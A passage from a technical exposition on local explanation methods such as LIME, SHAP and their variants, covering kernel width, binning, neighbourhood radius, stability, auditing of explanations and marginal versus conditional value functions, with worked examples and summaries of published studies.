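The surrogate's output is also usually wrong for the explained input itself. The surrogate gives the same output for every input in the same set of bins. For a linear model, this is the model's output at the weighted average of the copies in those bins, so it is wrong unless the model gives the explained input that same output. In 100 repetitions of the example above, the errors clustered around a nonzero value, although an ordinary linear fit would have reproduced the model exactly.

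### Why a narrower kernel does not give the gradient

C-LIME's coefficients approach the gradient as its neighbourhood shrinks, because it draws new copies closer to the input and fits the line to their actual values. LIME draws the same copies at any kernel width and only changes their weights. As the width goes to zero, the only copies that still count are those in all of the input's bins, and all of their indicators are 1. For every one of them, the surrogate's output is

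b + w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d

Least squares can determine this total but not how to divide it among the terms. The penalty then sets the weights to zero, so the constant b reproduces the average output by itself and the explanation attributes nothing to any feature.

Gaudel and colleagues observed this in a random forest that classified wines. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, and raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. For the two wines whose fits they plotted, the surrogate never explained more than about 60% of the variation in the model's output.

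They had switched the bins off, so the bins cannot be the only cause. According to the documentation, LIME without bins draws its copies from a bell curve centred on the average of the training data, not on the explained input. In a table with twelve numerical features and the default kernel width, the centre of the weighted copies lies 87% of the way from the input to that average. A narrow enough kernel would move the centre to the input, but then few if any of the 5,000 copies would be close enough to have a noticeable weight.

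For the standard version with bins, Garreau and von Luxburg state that the coefficients go to zero as the width does, and their experiments agree. The cause must be the penalty and the limited number of copies, because their formula for linear models, given below, does not contain the width. With unlimited copies and no penalty, each coefficient would tend to the difference between the model's average output inside all of the applicant's bins and its average output when only that feature has left its bin. This difference is a sensible measure of the feature's effect rather than a slope.

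### What the default version reports

For a linear model, the default version of LIME gives feature j the coefficient

βⱼ = aⱼ × (mean of xⱼ in the input's bin − average of its means in the other bins)

The default weights depend only on which bins a copy has left, not on where it lies within a bin. Changing the kernel width therefore cannot make a feature's coefficient zero, but changing the bins can.

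In a hypothetical example, the largest loan on offer is half of income minus a quarter of debt, and the four income bins have means of $25,000, $45,000, $65,000 and $105,000.

| Income bin | Mean income | Slope | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $35,000 | $25,000 | 0.5 | −23.3 |
| $35,000 to $55,000 | $45,000 | 0.5 | −10 |
| $55,000 to $75,000 | $65,000 | 0.5 | +3.3 |
| Above $75,000 | $105,000 | 0.5 | +30 |

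The slope is the same for every applicant, but LIME gives a coefficient of −10 to someone who earns $54,000 and +3.3 to someone who earns $56,000. Each coefficient is a contribution, in thousands of dollars of loan, relative to people in the other bins. A negative contribution is reasonable for an applicant in the second bin, who earns less than most, but negative coefficients have the wrong sign if they are read as slopes.

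If the top bin's mean were $125,000, the other three bins would average $65,000 and the coefficient for the third bin would be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect in a linear model with ten features whose values were spread evenly from −10 to 10. With four bins, LIME gave each feature the coefficient the formula predicts. With five bins, the explained input fell in the middle bin for every feature, and all ten coefficients were close to zero.

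For other models, the width does matter. When it is very large, each coefficient is the model's average output inside the applicant's bin minus its average output outside it, with the other features varying over their whole range. At smaller widths, the coefficient can have the opposite sign, as it did for one feature of a smooth model trained on wine data. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. Using a large width avoids the empty explanations but loses locality.

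Apart from sampling noise, default LIME satisfies the additivity and dummy axioms of the Shapley value. It violates the efficiency axiom because the surrogate gives the same output for all inputs that fall in the same bins, while the model may give different outputs for them.

### Images

An image classifier may take hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so LIME explains patches instead. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure. An algorithm called quickshift divides the image into patches of similar colour, about 60 for a typical photograph. LIME then makes 1,000 copies, in each of which every patch has an even chance of being replaced by its own average colour. The weights depend on the cosine distance between a copy's indicators and a list of ones. With a fraction t of the patches replaced and the default width of 0.25, the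 weight is

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² ÷ 0.125)

A copy with half of its patches replaced therefore has a weight of 0.50.

For a linear model, a patch's coefficient tends to the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's slope times the difference between its value and the replacement colour. This is again a contribution and does not depend on the width. If the replacement is the patch's average colour and all its pixels have the same slope, the differences cancel and the coefficient is zero, however steep the slope.

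Neural networks are not linear between the original image and the one with every patch replaced, so the gradient at the original predicts LIME's result poorly. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore used integrated gradients, which average the slopes along the straight line between the two images. The sum of these integrated gradients over a patch approximates LIME's coefficient. Garreau and Mardaoui compared each method's five highest-ranked patches using the *Jaccard index*, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists would score about 0.05 on the photographs.

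| Network | Images | Jaccard index, top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Small (CIFAR-10) | 0.99 |
| Twelve layers | Small (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | Photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | Photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | Photographs | 0.35 |

An index of 0.35 means the lists share two or three patches out of five. The approximation is therefore good for simple networks but loose for the large ones that people most want explained. Even where the rankings agree, the coefficients differ considerably. The approximation fails for random forests because their slopes are zero almost everywhere, while LIME's coefficients are not.

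The result also depends on how the patches divide the image. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only when a certain shape is fully visible. If one patch contains the whole shape, it gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape is spread over p patches, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ when the kernel is wide, so four patches get about 1/8 each, which adds up to only about a half. A patch that contains a tiny corner of the shape gets the same coefficient as one that contains most of it. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues tested four patch algorithms on biological images in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly. Quickshift, the default, agreed least with the areas a human had marked as relevant.

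### Text

For text, the features are the distinct words of the document. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) explains that LIME first draws the number of words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then deletes every occurrence of the words it picks. In a document with 30 distinct words, one copy in 30 lacks only a single word. Image LIME almost never produces a copy with only one patch replaced, so text LIME samples the area close to its input much better. The kernel is the same as for images, but the software writes the default width as 25 because it multiplies distances by 100.

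Mardaoui and Garreau studied models that use *TF-IDF* values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document but rare in the whole collection. For a linear model of these values, a word's LIME coefficient is about

1.36 × (the model's weight for the word) × (the word's TF-IDF value)

As with images, this is a contribution rather than a slope. The factor exceeds 1 mainly because the values are rescaled to a fixed total length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and many words, but the formula also matched 100 runs at the default settings on a document with 29 distinct words.

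LIME also did well on a small decision tree that checked for the word "food", or for "about" and "everything" together. It gave large coefficients to those three words and coefficients near zero to the other words in the review. In a different example, however, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which is not far below the default of 0.25. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

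### Differences between runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on the same image, using 16,384 copies each time, and the Jaccard index of the two explanations was below 0.4.

They attribute the problem to tiny weights. In the kernel they analyse, a copy with k patches replaced has a weight of exp(−k ÷ σ²), where σ is the kernel width. At a width of 0.25, replacing one patch reduces the weight to about 10⁻⁷, and replacing ten reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. For an image with 20 patches, only about two copies in 100,000 have at most one patch replaced, so a sample of 16,384 copies will probably contain none. The penalty in the regression then outweighs the data and shrinks the coefficients towards zero, where small random differences in the sample can decide their order.

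This reasoning is correct for that kernel, but Garreau and Mardaoui describe a different kernel for the public image software. In that software, a typical copy has a weight of about 0.5, and the penalty hardly matters. Sampling error remains, since 1,000 copies have to determine about 60 coefficients. Using more copies reduces that error but requires proportionally more runs of the model.

LIME's explanations are more stable on tabular data. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used twelve features to explain a random forest's predictions of whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Between two LIME runs of 5,000 copies each, the median rank correlation of the features was 0.944, and the top three features were typically the same. For KernelSHAP, the correlation was 0.997. Age's share of the total attribution varied five times as much under LIME as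 under KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP was more stable partly because each explanation used about 60,000 model evaluations (1,500 coalitions with 40 reference people each), twelve times as many as LIME.

### s-LIME and GLIME

Both main repairs control locality by changing where the copies are drawn instead of reweighting distant ones. In s-LIME, Gaudel and colleagues draw copies at distances that match the chosen width and weight them all equally. For tables, they add Gaussian noise to the input's actual values. For images, they fade each patch partly towards black instead of replacing it. This makes the indicators continuous, and the coefficients approach a gradient with respect to the patches or features as the width shrinks.

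Gaudel and colleagues compared s-LIME with LIME, each at the width that gave it the best average fit. For models whose important features were known, they also measured *recall*, the fraction of those features that the explanation included.

| Model and data | LIME | s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| R², logistic regression, defendants | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| R², small neural network, defendants | 0.31 | 0.79 |
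| R², small neural network, diabetes | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| R², VGG16 network, handwritten digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| R², random forest, defendants | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recall, logistic regression, defendants | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Recall, logistic regression, diabetes | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The R² figures make s-LIME look somewhat better than it is, because each method is scored on its own neighbourhood and s-LIME can pick one that is easier to fit. Recall does not have this problem. On the defendant data, LIME missed almost half of the features that a simple logistic regression used, while s-LIME found them all.

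The limitations of s-LIME come from its use of small continuous changes. It has no version for text, because a word cannot be partly deleted. On decision trees and random forests, a narrow neighbourhood gives coefficients of zero, and the user has to widen it until it includes some of the jumps in the model's output. For a deep network on time-series data, the best width differed by a factor of 200 among three inputs, so one setting may not suit a whole data set.

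GLIME is a family of methods by Tan and colleagues. Its binomial version keeps LIME's on/off patches but draws copies in proportion to their kernel weights, so all copies count equally in the fit. It converges to the same limit as LIME with Tan and colleagues' kernel, but needs far fewer copies.

The binomial version converges faster, but it needs a kernel wider than 0.25 to be useful. At that width, it replaces each patch only once in about 8.9 million draws. For an image with 20 patches, a run of 16,384 copies would almost certainly contain only unaltered copies of the image, so every coefficient would be zero. The explanation would be stable across runs but would contain no information about the model.

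The Gaussian version of GLIME makes a larger change by adding noise to the original image instead of replacing patches. LIME's standard copies of a photograph lie far from the original, at about 0.7 times the norm of its pixel vector, and all lie towards the replacement image. In Tan and colleagues' example, LIME's R² is close to zero. Gaussian noise samples the local neighbourhood on all sides of the original, which improves the fit and makes the explanation independent of a replacement colour. But the coefficients then describe small changes to a patch, so someone who wants to know whether the classifier would still recognise a dog without its head needs copies with the head removed.

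Another variant, DLIME, fits its surrogate to real training records similar to the input instead of randomly altered copies of it. This removes the randomness, though Tan and colleagues warn that it may overfit.

### LIME and SHAP when a feature is binned

The table of income bins showed how much LIME's own binning affects its coefficients. Engineers also bin features for other reasons before a model or an explanation method receives them. Patel tested how this changes LIME and KernelSHAP explanations. He trained the income model once and kept it fixed. Before passing each age to the model, he replaced it with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins. The bins had either equal widths or equal numbers of people, which gave six conditions. With three bins of equal width, for example, everyone younger than about 41 counted as 29. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120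 people in every condition and switched off LIME's own binning in the main runs.

He compared each change in age's attribution with the change from rerunning the same method. KernelSHAP's typical change was larger than this noise in all six conditions, by factors of 2.4 to 59. LIME's was larger in only two, both with three bins. Only 0.8% to 5.8% of people changed predicted class, but 45% to 94% kept their class while their SHAP value for age changed by more than it would in almost any repeat run. The overall ranking of the features stayed nearly the same under both methods, so looking only at the top three would not have revealed these changes.

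LIME's smaller response does not make it more reliable than SHAP, because its noise was larger and the same change was harder to detect. Patel also notes that SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so any change in the output has to appear in them, whereas LIME's constant term can absorb it. For KernelSHAP, he proves that rounding age inside the model is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with the rounded age, compared with reference people whose ages are also rounded. Much of SHAP's change is therefore correct for the rounded ages, since a 23-year-old whom the system treats as 29 differs less from the average person.

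Rounding the ages barely changed LIME's R². Its median was 0.545 with the original ages and between 0.543 and 0.545 in all six conditions, even with three bins of equal width, where LIME's coefficient for age typically moved by more than three times its noise. This is probably because R² measures the fit for all twelve features together, and rounding one of them had little effect on the model's output. Switching LIME's own binning back on raised the median to about 0.62, but the coefficients then no longer described slopes. A user can tell from an R² of 0.545 that the surrogate misses almost half of the model's variation, but not that the coefficient for age depends on how age is stored.

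## How large should the neighbourhood be?

Even a best linear fit computed exactly can mislead if its perturbation radius, σ, does not suit the user's question. The weights approach the gradient as σ shrinks, but for some very simple functions the smallest radius gives the least useful answer.

### A wiggle, a step and a kink

Take f(x) = x + 0.1 × sin(100x) at x = 0, with Gaussian alterations. The slope is 1 + 10 × cos(100x), so the gradient at 0 is 11. Yet the function never differs from x by more than 0.1, and raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 1. Averaging the slope over the neighbourhood gives a fitted slope of

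1 + 10 × exp(−5000σ²)

| σ | Fitted slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.03 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.995 |

The fit is almost perfect at both ends of the table, although one slope is eleven times the other, so we cannot use R² to choose the radius. Someone who plans to change x by 1 needs the slope of 1, while an attacker looking for a tiny change with a large effect needs the slope of 11.

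On decision trees, where narrow neighbourhoods give slopes of zero, the fitted slope depends on how σ compares with the distance to the nearest step. Suppose a tree adds 10 points to the score of anyone who earns over $45,000, and our applicant earns $40,000. If a step has height 1 and lies at distance c from the input, the covariance of the change with the output is σφ(c/σ), where φ is the standard normal density (the bell curve with variance 1). Dividing by σ² gives a fitted slope of

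φ(c/σ) ÷ σ

This vanishes as σ goes to zero and is largest when σ = c. In the table, c is $5,000.

| σ for income | Fitted slope, points per $1,000 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $2,000 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| $5,000 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| $10,000 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| $20,000 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

Even the largest slope predicts that a $5,000 raise would add only 2.4 points, whereas a raise slightly above $5,000 would actually add 10. R² keeps rising after the slope has peaked, so an analyst who maximised R² would choose a neighbourhood much wider than the distance to the step. For a single step, R² cannot exceed 0.64, because a straight line cannot fit a step exactly.

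The function max(0, x), a building block of many neural networks, has no derivative at 0 because its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. For an input at 0, half of the altered copies fall on each side, so the fitted slope is ½ at every radius, although the function never has that slope. R² stays at 0.73, so shrinking the neighbourhood does not improve the fit. A user explaining this input needs both slopes, 1 for increases in x and 0 for decreases.

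### The costs of each extreme

Very small radii magnify any error in the outputs. Suppose the lender's original formula rounds scores to whole points, and an analyst fits a line to the scores at the applicant's income and at one income on either side. With incomes $100 apart, all three scores round to 60 and the slope is 0. With incomes $500 apart, the scores are 59, 60 and 61, and the slope is 2 points per thousand dollars. With incomes $5,000 apart, the slope is 1.3, close to the 1.27 that the unrounded scores would give.

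Random errors in the outputs also affect the fitted slope more when the radius is small. If each output has an independent error of typical size τ, the slope fitted from n copies has an error of about τ ÷ (σ√n). Halving the radius σ therefore requires four times as many copies for the same precision.

A larger radius leaves more of a curved model unexplained, as the cubic showed. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) fitted logistic regressions to points drawn evenly from a sphere around an input. As the sphere grew, the surrogates generally became less accurate and their coefficients changed. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) instead kept each surrogate fixed and measured its accuracy in spheres of different sizes. The surrogates were significantly less accurate close to the input than further out, because they had picked up patterns that mattered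 globally rather than locally. The two results are compatible because a surrogate fitted to distant points may be inaccurate near the input, even where one fitted in a small sphere can be accurate.

One good argument for wide neighbourhoods applies to methods that fit their explanations to real records instead of artificial copies, and so can overfit those records. Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse such explanations can fit new records than the records they were fitted to. The limit increases with a factor that ranges from 1, when all neighbourhoods coincide, to √m, when the neighbourhoods of m records do not overlap. Widening the neighbourhoods makes them overlap more, which lowers this factor but usually worsens the fit.

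### Distance in many dimensions

A radius that looks small for each feature can put every copy far from the input. With d features, the squared length of an alteration averages dσ², so its length is usually close to σ√d. That is about 3σ for ten features, but 388σ for the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Much closer copies are rare. With 100 features, the chance that a copy falls within half the typical distance is below one in ten trillion.

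The effect of adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to every feature depends on the model. If the output depends on a single weighted sum of the features, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, the noise changes the sum by about σ however many features there are. If the output depends on the distance to a stored example, the effect usually grows with the number of features. The effect also depends on the data. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so a noisy copy can be further from its original than another real photograph is.

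In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest box around an input in which an explanation stays accurate. In their synthetic test, the model's output near the input is the sum of all the features, but the explanation gives each feature a slope of 0.75 instead of 1. They allow an error of at most 0.25. At a corner of a box with half-width w, the errors for all d features add up to 0.25 × d × w, so the largest acceptable half-width is 1/d, or 0.0001 with 10,000 features.

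A requirement that covers only typical copies is much easier to meet. Under Gaussian noise, the errors partly cancel and the total is about 0.25 × σ√d. The radius then has to shrink only in proportion to 1/√d, so σ can be 0.01 for 10,000 features. A guarantee for every input in the neighbourhood therefore requires a far smaller neighbourhood than accuracy on average does.

### Similar inputs with different explanations

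With a small radius, two people with nearly identical records can get very different explanations, though they would expect similar ones. Between x = 0 and x = 0.031, the wiggly function's gradient falls from 11 to −9 while its output changes by only 0.03. With a radius of 0.05 or more, the fitted slope is almost exactly 1 at both points.

Trained models can behave in the same way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched near each input for the point where the explanation changed most relative to the change in the input. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between nearby inputs. In one test, the search made a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The model's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map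 of gradients looked completely different. Overall, methods that alter inputs were less stable than methods that use gradients.

Part of LIME's instability in this test may come from its random sampling, because dividing by a tiny distance magnifies any difference between two runs. Comparing repeated runs on the same input, as Patel did, would show how much of the instability comes from sampling. The results for SHAP on the neural network and for the gradient maps are harder to dismiss, because computing exact SHAP values or gradients involves no random sampling.

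Later comparisons have mostly agreed. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found that LIME and SHAP had much lower average robustness scores than DeepLIFT on the same neural network, so it left both out of its combined explanations. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study by Pawlicki in which shuffling SHAP's input values disturbed the explanations more than adding Gaussian noise or inserting medians did. The size of the effect varied between data sets.

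For C-LIME and SmoothGrad, a larger radius limits how much the explanation can change between two inputs. Agarwal and colleagues put the limit at G ÷ (2σ) times the distance between the inputs, where σ is the radius and G is the greatest length of the model's gradient, but the constant ½ is too small. For the function |x|, G is 1, but the fitted slope near 0 changes at a rate of 0.8 ÷ σ. Replacing ½ with 0.8 makes the bound correct. The number of features does not appear in the bound, although the distance between two inputs usually grows with it.

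However, stability isn't always desirable. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first split is at 3 on some feature. Inputs at 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use entirely different features, so correct explanations of the two should differ. A linear fit with a radius of 0.001 for that feature would describe each branch separately. A radius of 1 would give both inputs nearly the same mixture of the two branches, which is far more stable but conceals the split.

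Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for a bug wants to see erratic behaviour, while a scientist using a model to study the world wants only the patterns that persist. One remedy is to measure stability differently. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses a score from earlier work by Xu-Darme and colleagues that penalises a change in the explanation only if the model's behaviour has not changed. This score is fairer to the decision tree, but someone still has to choose the neighbourhood in which to judge the model's behaviour.

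### Features the model does not use

A wide neighbourhood can also give weight to features that play no part near the input. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study this model with six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

f = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and f = x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

For a person with a negative x₆, the model uses only x₁ and x₂. SHAP still gives x₃ a score because it averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. In half of these orders, x₃ is revealed before x₆ and changes the expected output by ½x₃, because the second formula applies half of the time. In the other half, x₆ is already known and revealing x₃ changes nothing. The SHAP value of x₃ is therefore ¼x₃, while that of x₁ is ¾x₁. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 0.9, the unused feature x₃ scores 0.225, higher than the 0.15 for x₁.

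Amoukou and Brunel compared each method's two highest-ranked features with the two that the model used, not counting the switch. SHAP found 41% of the features used, and LIME found 53%. A global method, which gives every input the same ranking, found 50%.

The SHAP figure is surprisingly low. With the exact values above, SHAP should find about 80% of the used features, or roughly 70% if the switch can also take one of the top two places. The test also tends to penalise methods that rank features by their contributions. When x₁ is close to zero, it contributes almost nothing to the prediction, so ranking it low is a mistake only if the user wants to know which features the model uses.

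A best linear fit with a suitable radius would do much better. If the person is at distance c from the switch, a share Φ(c/σ) of the Gaussian copies stay on the person's side of it. The average slope is then Φ(c/σ) for x₁ and x₂, and 1 − Φ(c/σ) for x₃ and x₄.

| σ | Weight of x₁ and x₂ | Weight of x₃ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance to the switch | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Equal to the distance | 0.84 | 0.16 |
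| Ten times the distance | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The failure thus comes from the breadth of the neighbourhoods that SHAP and standard LIME use, and not from fitting a line.

Amoukou and Brunel propose choosing the neighbourhood by the model's behaviour rather than by distance. Their method, R-LOCO, leaves out each feature in turn and records how much worse the prediction becomes for each person. It then groups people with similar results and reports each group's averages. On the model above, R-LOCO found 97% of the features the model used. On a model with products of features, it found 67%, compared with 44% for SHAP and LIME.

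R-LOCO measures how much a feature matters to a group, so it doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction, or estimate how a change would affect one applicant. It can also merge groups that it should separate. If a model returns x₂ for positive x₁ and −x₂ for negative x₁, leaving out either feature causes the same squared error on both sides. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording signed errors, which separates the two sides in this case.

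One test of how much LIME depends on its kernel width used a random forest trained on records of 1,000 German loan applicants. Halving the width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. Some reversals may be sampling noise, since a coefficient near zero can change sign between two runs. Still, a lender that used such coefficients in refusal notices could tell an applicant that a feature helped when the coefficient at another reasonable width would indicate that it hurt.

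### Choosing and certifying a radius

The most defensible radius matches the size of the changes the user has in mind. An applicant who hopes for a raise of about $5,000 needs a fit over incomes within about $5,000 of their current income. Each feature needs its own radius, because $5,000 of income and five years of credit history are not comparable.

When the purpose is unclear, an analyst can report the slope and R² at several radii to show patterns that a single slope and R² would hide. For the wiggly function, these values show two patterns at different scales. For the step, they show that the prediction stays constant within $1,000 of the applicant's income but changes within $5,000.

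Choosing the size automatically is riskier. For almost any smooth model, R² approaches 1 as the radius shrinks, so maximising R² would favour a tiny neighbourhood. For a step function, it would favour a huge one. *BELLA* (2023) avoids tiny neighbourhoods by fitting its lines to real records. It sorts the training data by distance from the input, starts with at least twice as many records as there are features, and adds one record at a time. It keeps the neighbourhood with the highest lower confidence limit on the quality of the fit, which penalises small samples. This protects against chance results, but the neighbourhood that is easiest to fit may not contain the change the applicant is considering.

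Dhurandhar and colleagues start with a given explanation and search for the largest box in which it stays accurate. Their program tests random points in a box, enlarges the box if the explanation is accurate at all of them, and shrinks it otherwise. In a synthetic test with ten features, where the correct half-width is 0.1, one version of the search returned 0.142 after 10 runs of the model per box and 0.1 after 10,000. Another version still returned 0.117 after 10,000.

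Such a certificate holds only with some probability, because the search can miss a small region where the explanation fails. The probability depends on what share of the box has errors close to the worst one. Nobody knows that share in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same sample.

Even so, the boxes can save computation. On home-equity credit records, reusing LIME's explanations within their boxes covered the data with less than 20% of the model runs LIME would otherwise need. The boxes were typically much larger for LIME than for SHAP. Dhurandhar and colleagues conclude that LIME's explanations generalise better, but their test uses SHAP's contributions as if they were slopes.

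*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) jointly certifies an explanation's minimum faithfulness to the model and its maximum instability. It warns that under some conditions the certificate for a prediction can still hold when the explanation is no longer faithful. A user who saw only the prediction's certificate would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

### Training models to be locally linear

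If no radius gives a good fit, a developer can change the model. ExpO, a method from *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019), does this by adding a penalty during training. For each training input, it draws random points from a Gaussian neighbourhood, fits a line to the model's outputs at those points and adds the line's average squared error to the quantity that training minimises. A setting controls how much this penalty counts relative to accurate predictions.

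ExpO's penalty is zero for a linear model, however steep, whereas a limit on the size of the gradient would penalise a steep one. ExpO also lets the developer choose the scale on which the model should be linear, which a penalty based on the gradient at one point cannot do. Training with a neighbourhood radius larger than a fast wiggle in the model's output would remove the wiggle, while a much smaller radius would leave it in place.

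Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression data sets and one medical data set, after scaling every feature to a variance of 1. They trained with a radius of 0.5 and measured the explanations at a radius of 0.1. The explanations' errors fell by at least about 25%, and often by more than half. Predictions were about as accurate as before, and more accurate on three of the regression data sets. For one house in a data set on Boston-style housing prices, a variant of the method cut the error of LIME's explanation from 1.15 to 0.02.

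Plumb and colleagues also asked people to raise a predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, with a new explanation after each change. The 54 participants in the final analysis needed 8.0 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.5 with the ordinary model. This suggests that a better linear fit helps people find changes that raise the prediction, as it should, although the participants saw unnamed features and could make any change they liked.

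Li and colleagues give a reason why accuracy need not suffer. They prove that a model's error on new data is limited by its training error, the error of its local explanations and a term for the complexity of those explanations. A model that simple functions can describe locally is therefore less likely to have memorised its training data.

ExpO cannot help explain a model that is already in use. The basic version also needs more random points than there are features, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of features. Plumb and colleagues therefore offer a version that alters one randomly chosen feature at a time. It needs less computation, but its improvements were smaller on average. Neither version guarantees a good fit for an input unlike the training data.

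### Auditing explanations

A lender that chooses the radius can pick one that makes its model look fair, or it can invent the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect this by pooling what applicants receive. Their auditor sees a random sample of applicants, with each one's decision and explanation, but cannot run the model.

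In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework, an explanation consists of a region around a person and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. The auditor can test the rule only on other people in the sample who fall inside the region. They define *locality* as the smallest share of the population that any region contains, and prove that the number of people an audit needs grows roughly as 1 divided by the locality. They also describe an audit that succeeds with about that many people, so the result cannot be improved much.

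If a region contains one applicant in a thousand, the auditor needs about 10,000 applicants to find ten from that region. A regulator might be able to get that many for a large lender, but regions can be far smaller when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For any ball around a point on the outer sphere, either a linear explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the data.

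Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose the spacing of the spheres to produce this result, and a lender's data may be much less difficult. They believe that explanations of images have the same problem, since a linear rule that describes one photograph would rarely work for another. A SHAP explanation does not specify a region or a rule for other inputs, so their results do not cover SHAP, and an auditor cannot define this test from SHAP values alone.

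They conclude that outsiders such as applicants' groups will often be unable to verify explanations, and that an effective auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor who can run the model could create test inputs inside a region instead of waiting for real people to fall there. The region's size would then no longer limit the audit, but the lender would have to disclose it, because weights without a radius give the auditor nothing definite to check.

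## What should replace a missing feature?

LIME and SHAP both run the model on versions of an applicant's data with some values replaced. When features are correlated, many of these inputs could not occur. Suppose a lender's applicant is 50 and has 30 years of credit history. Replacing only the age may produce a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The lender never trained its model on such people, so the model's output for them may be meaningless.

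Amoukou and Brunel note that LIME's standard sampling ignores dependencies between features. KernelSHAP takes all its replacement values from one real person at a time. Those values are consistent with each other, but they may not fit the values it keeps from the person whose prediction it explains.

### Two value functions

SHAP's value function, as Lundberg and Lee defined it, is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

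where x_S stands for the applicant's known values. This is the *conditional* version, which averages only over people who share those values. The *marginal* version is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

where X_R stands for the remaining features of a person drawn at random from the reference data. If only the applicant's age is known, the marginal version fills in credit histories from people of every age, and the conditional version fills them in from other 50-year-olds. Some researchers call the two versions interventional and observational.

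The two versions always agree if the features are independent, because knowing some features gives no information about the others. Otherwise, the two versions differ for at least some models.

KernelSHAP computes the marginal version, which Lundberg and Lee justified as an approximation that assumes the features are independent. Researchers have since disagreed about whether this approximation is an error to correct or the better definition.

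### Two columns that always match

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, as x₁ from the application form and x₂ from a tax return, and the two figures are equal for everyone. Both are measured relative to the average, so each has a mean of zero. The model f = x₁ ignores the tax return, and we explain its output of 1 at (1, 1).

With no features known, the expected output is 0. Under the marginal version, learning x₁ raises it to 1 and learning x₂ changes nothing, so the SHAP values are 1 and 0. Under the conditional version, learning x₂ also raises it to 1, because x₁ must have the same value. The feature learned first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½.

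The model f = 101x₁ − 100x₂ gives every real applicant the same output as the first model does, because the two columns always match.

| Model | Value function | v, x₁ known | v, x₂ known | v, both known | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| x₁ | Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| 101x₁ − 100x₂ | Marginal | 101 | −100 | 1 | 101 and −100 |
| 101x₁ − 100x₂ | Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |

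The conditional values attribute part of the first model's output to the tax return, which that model ignores. The marginal values for the second model are very large, although the output they explain is only 1. They would still be useful to an engineer worried about typing errors, because the second model's output falls by 100 if a clerk enters the tax return's figure one unit too high. The same error does not change the first model's output.

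Best linear fits have the same ambiguity. If the alterations keep the two columns equal, any two weights that add up to 1 fit both models perfectly, and adding a tiny penalty on large weights makes each weight ½. If the alterations change the columns separately, the fit recovers the weights in each model's formula.

Real features rarely match exactly. If x₁ and x₂ are instead jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional SHAP values for f = x₁ at (1, 1) are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. So x₂ gets some credit whenever ρ is positive, even though f does not use it.

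### Faithful to the model

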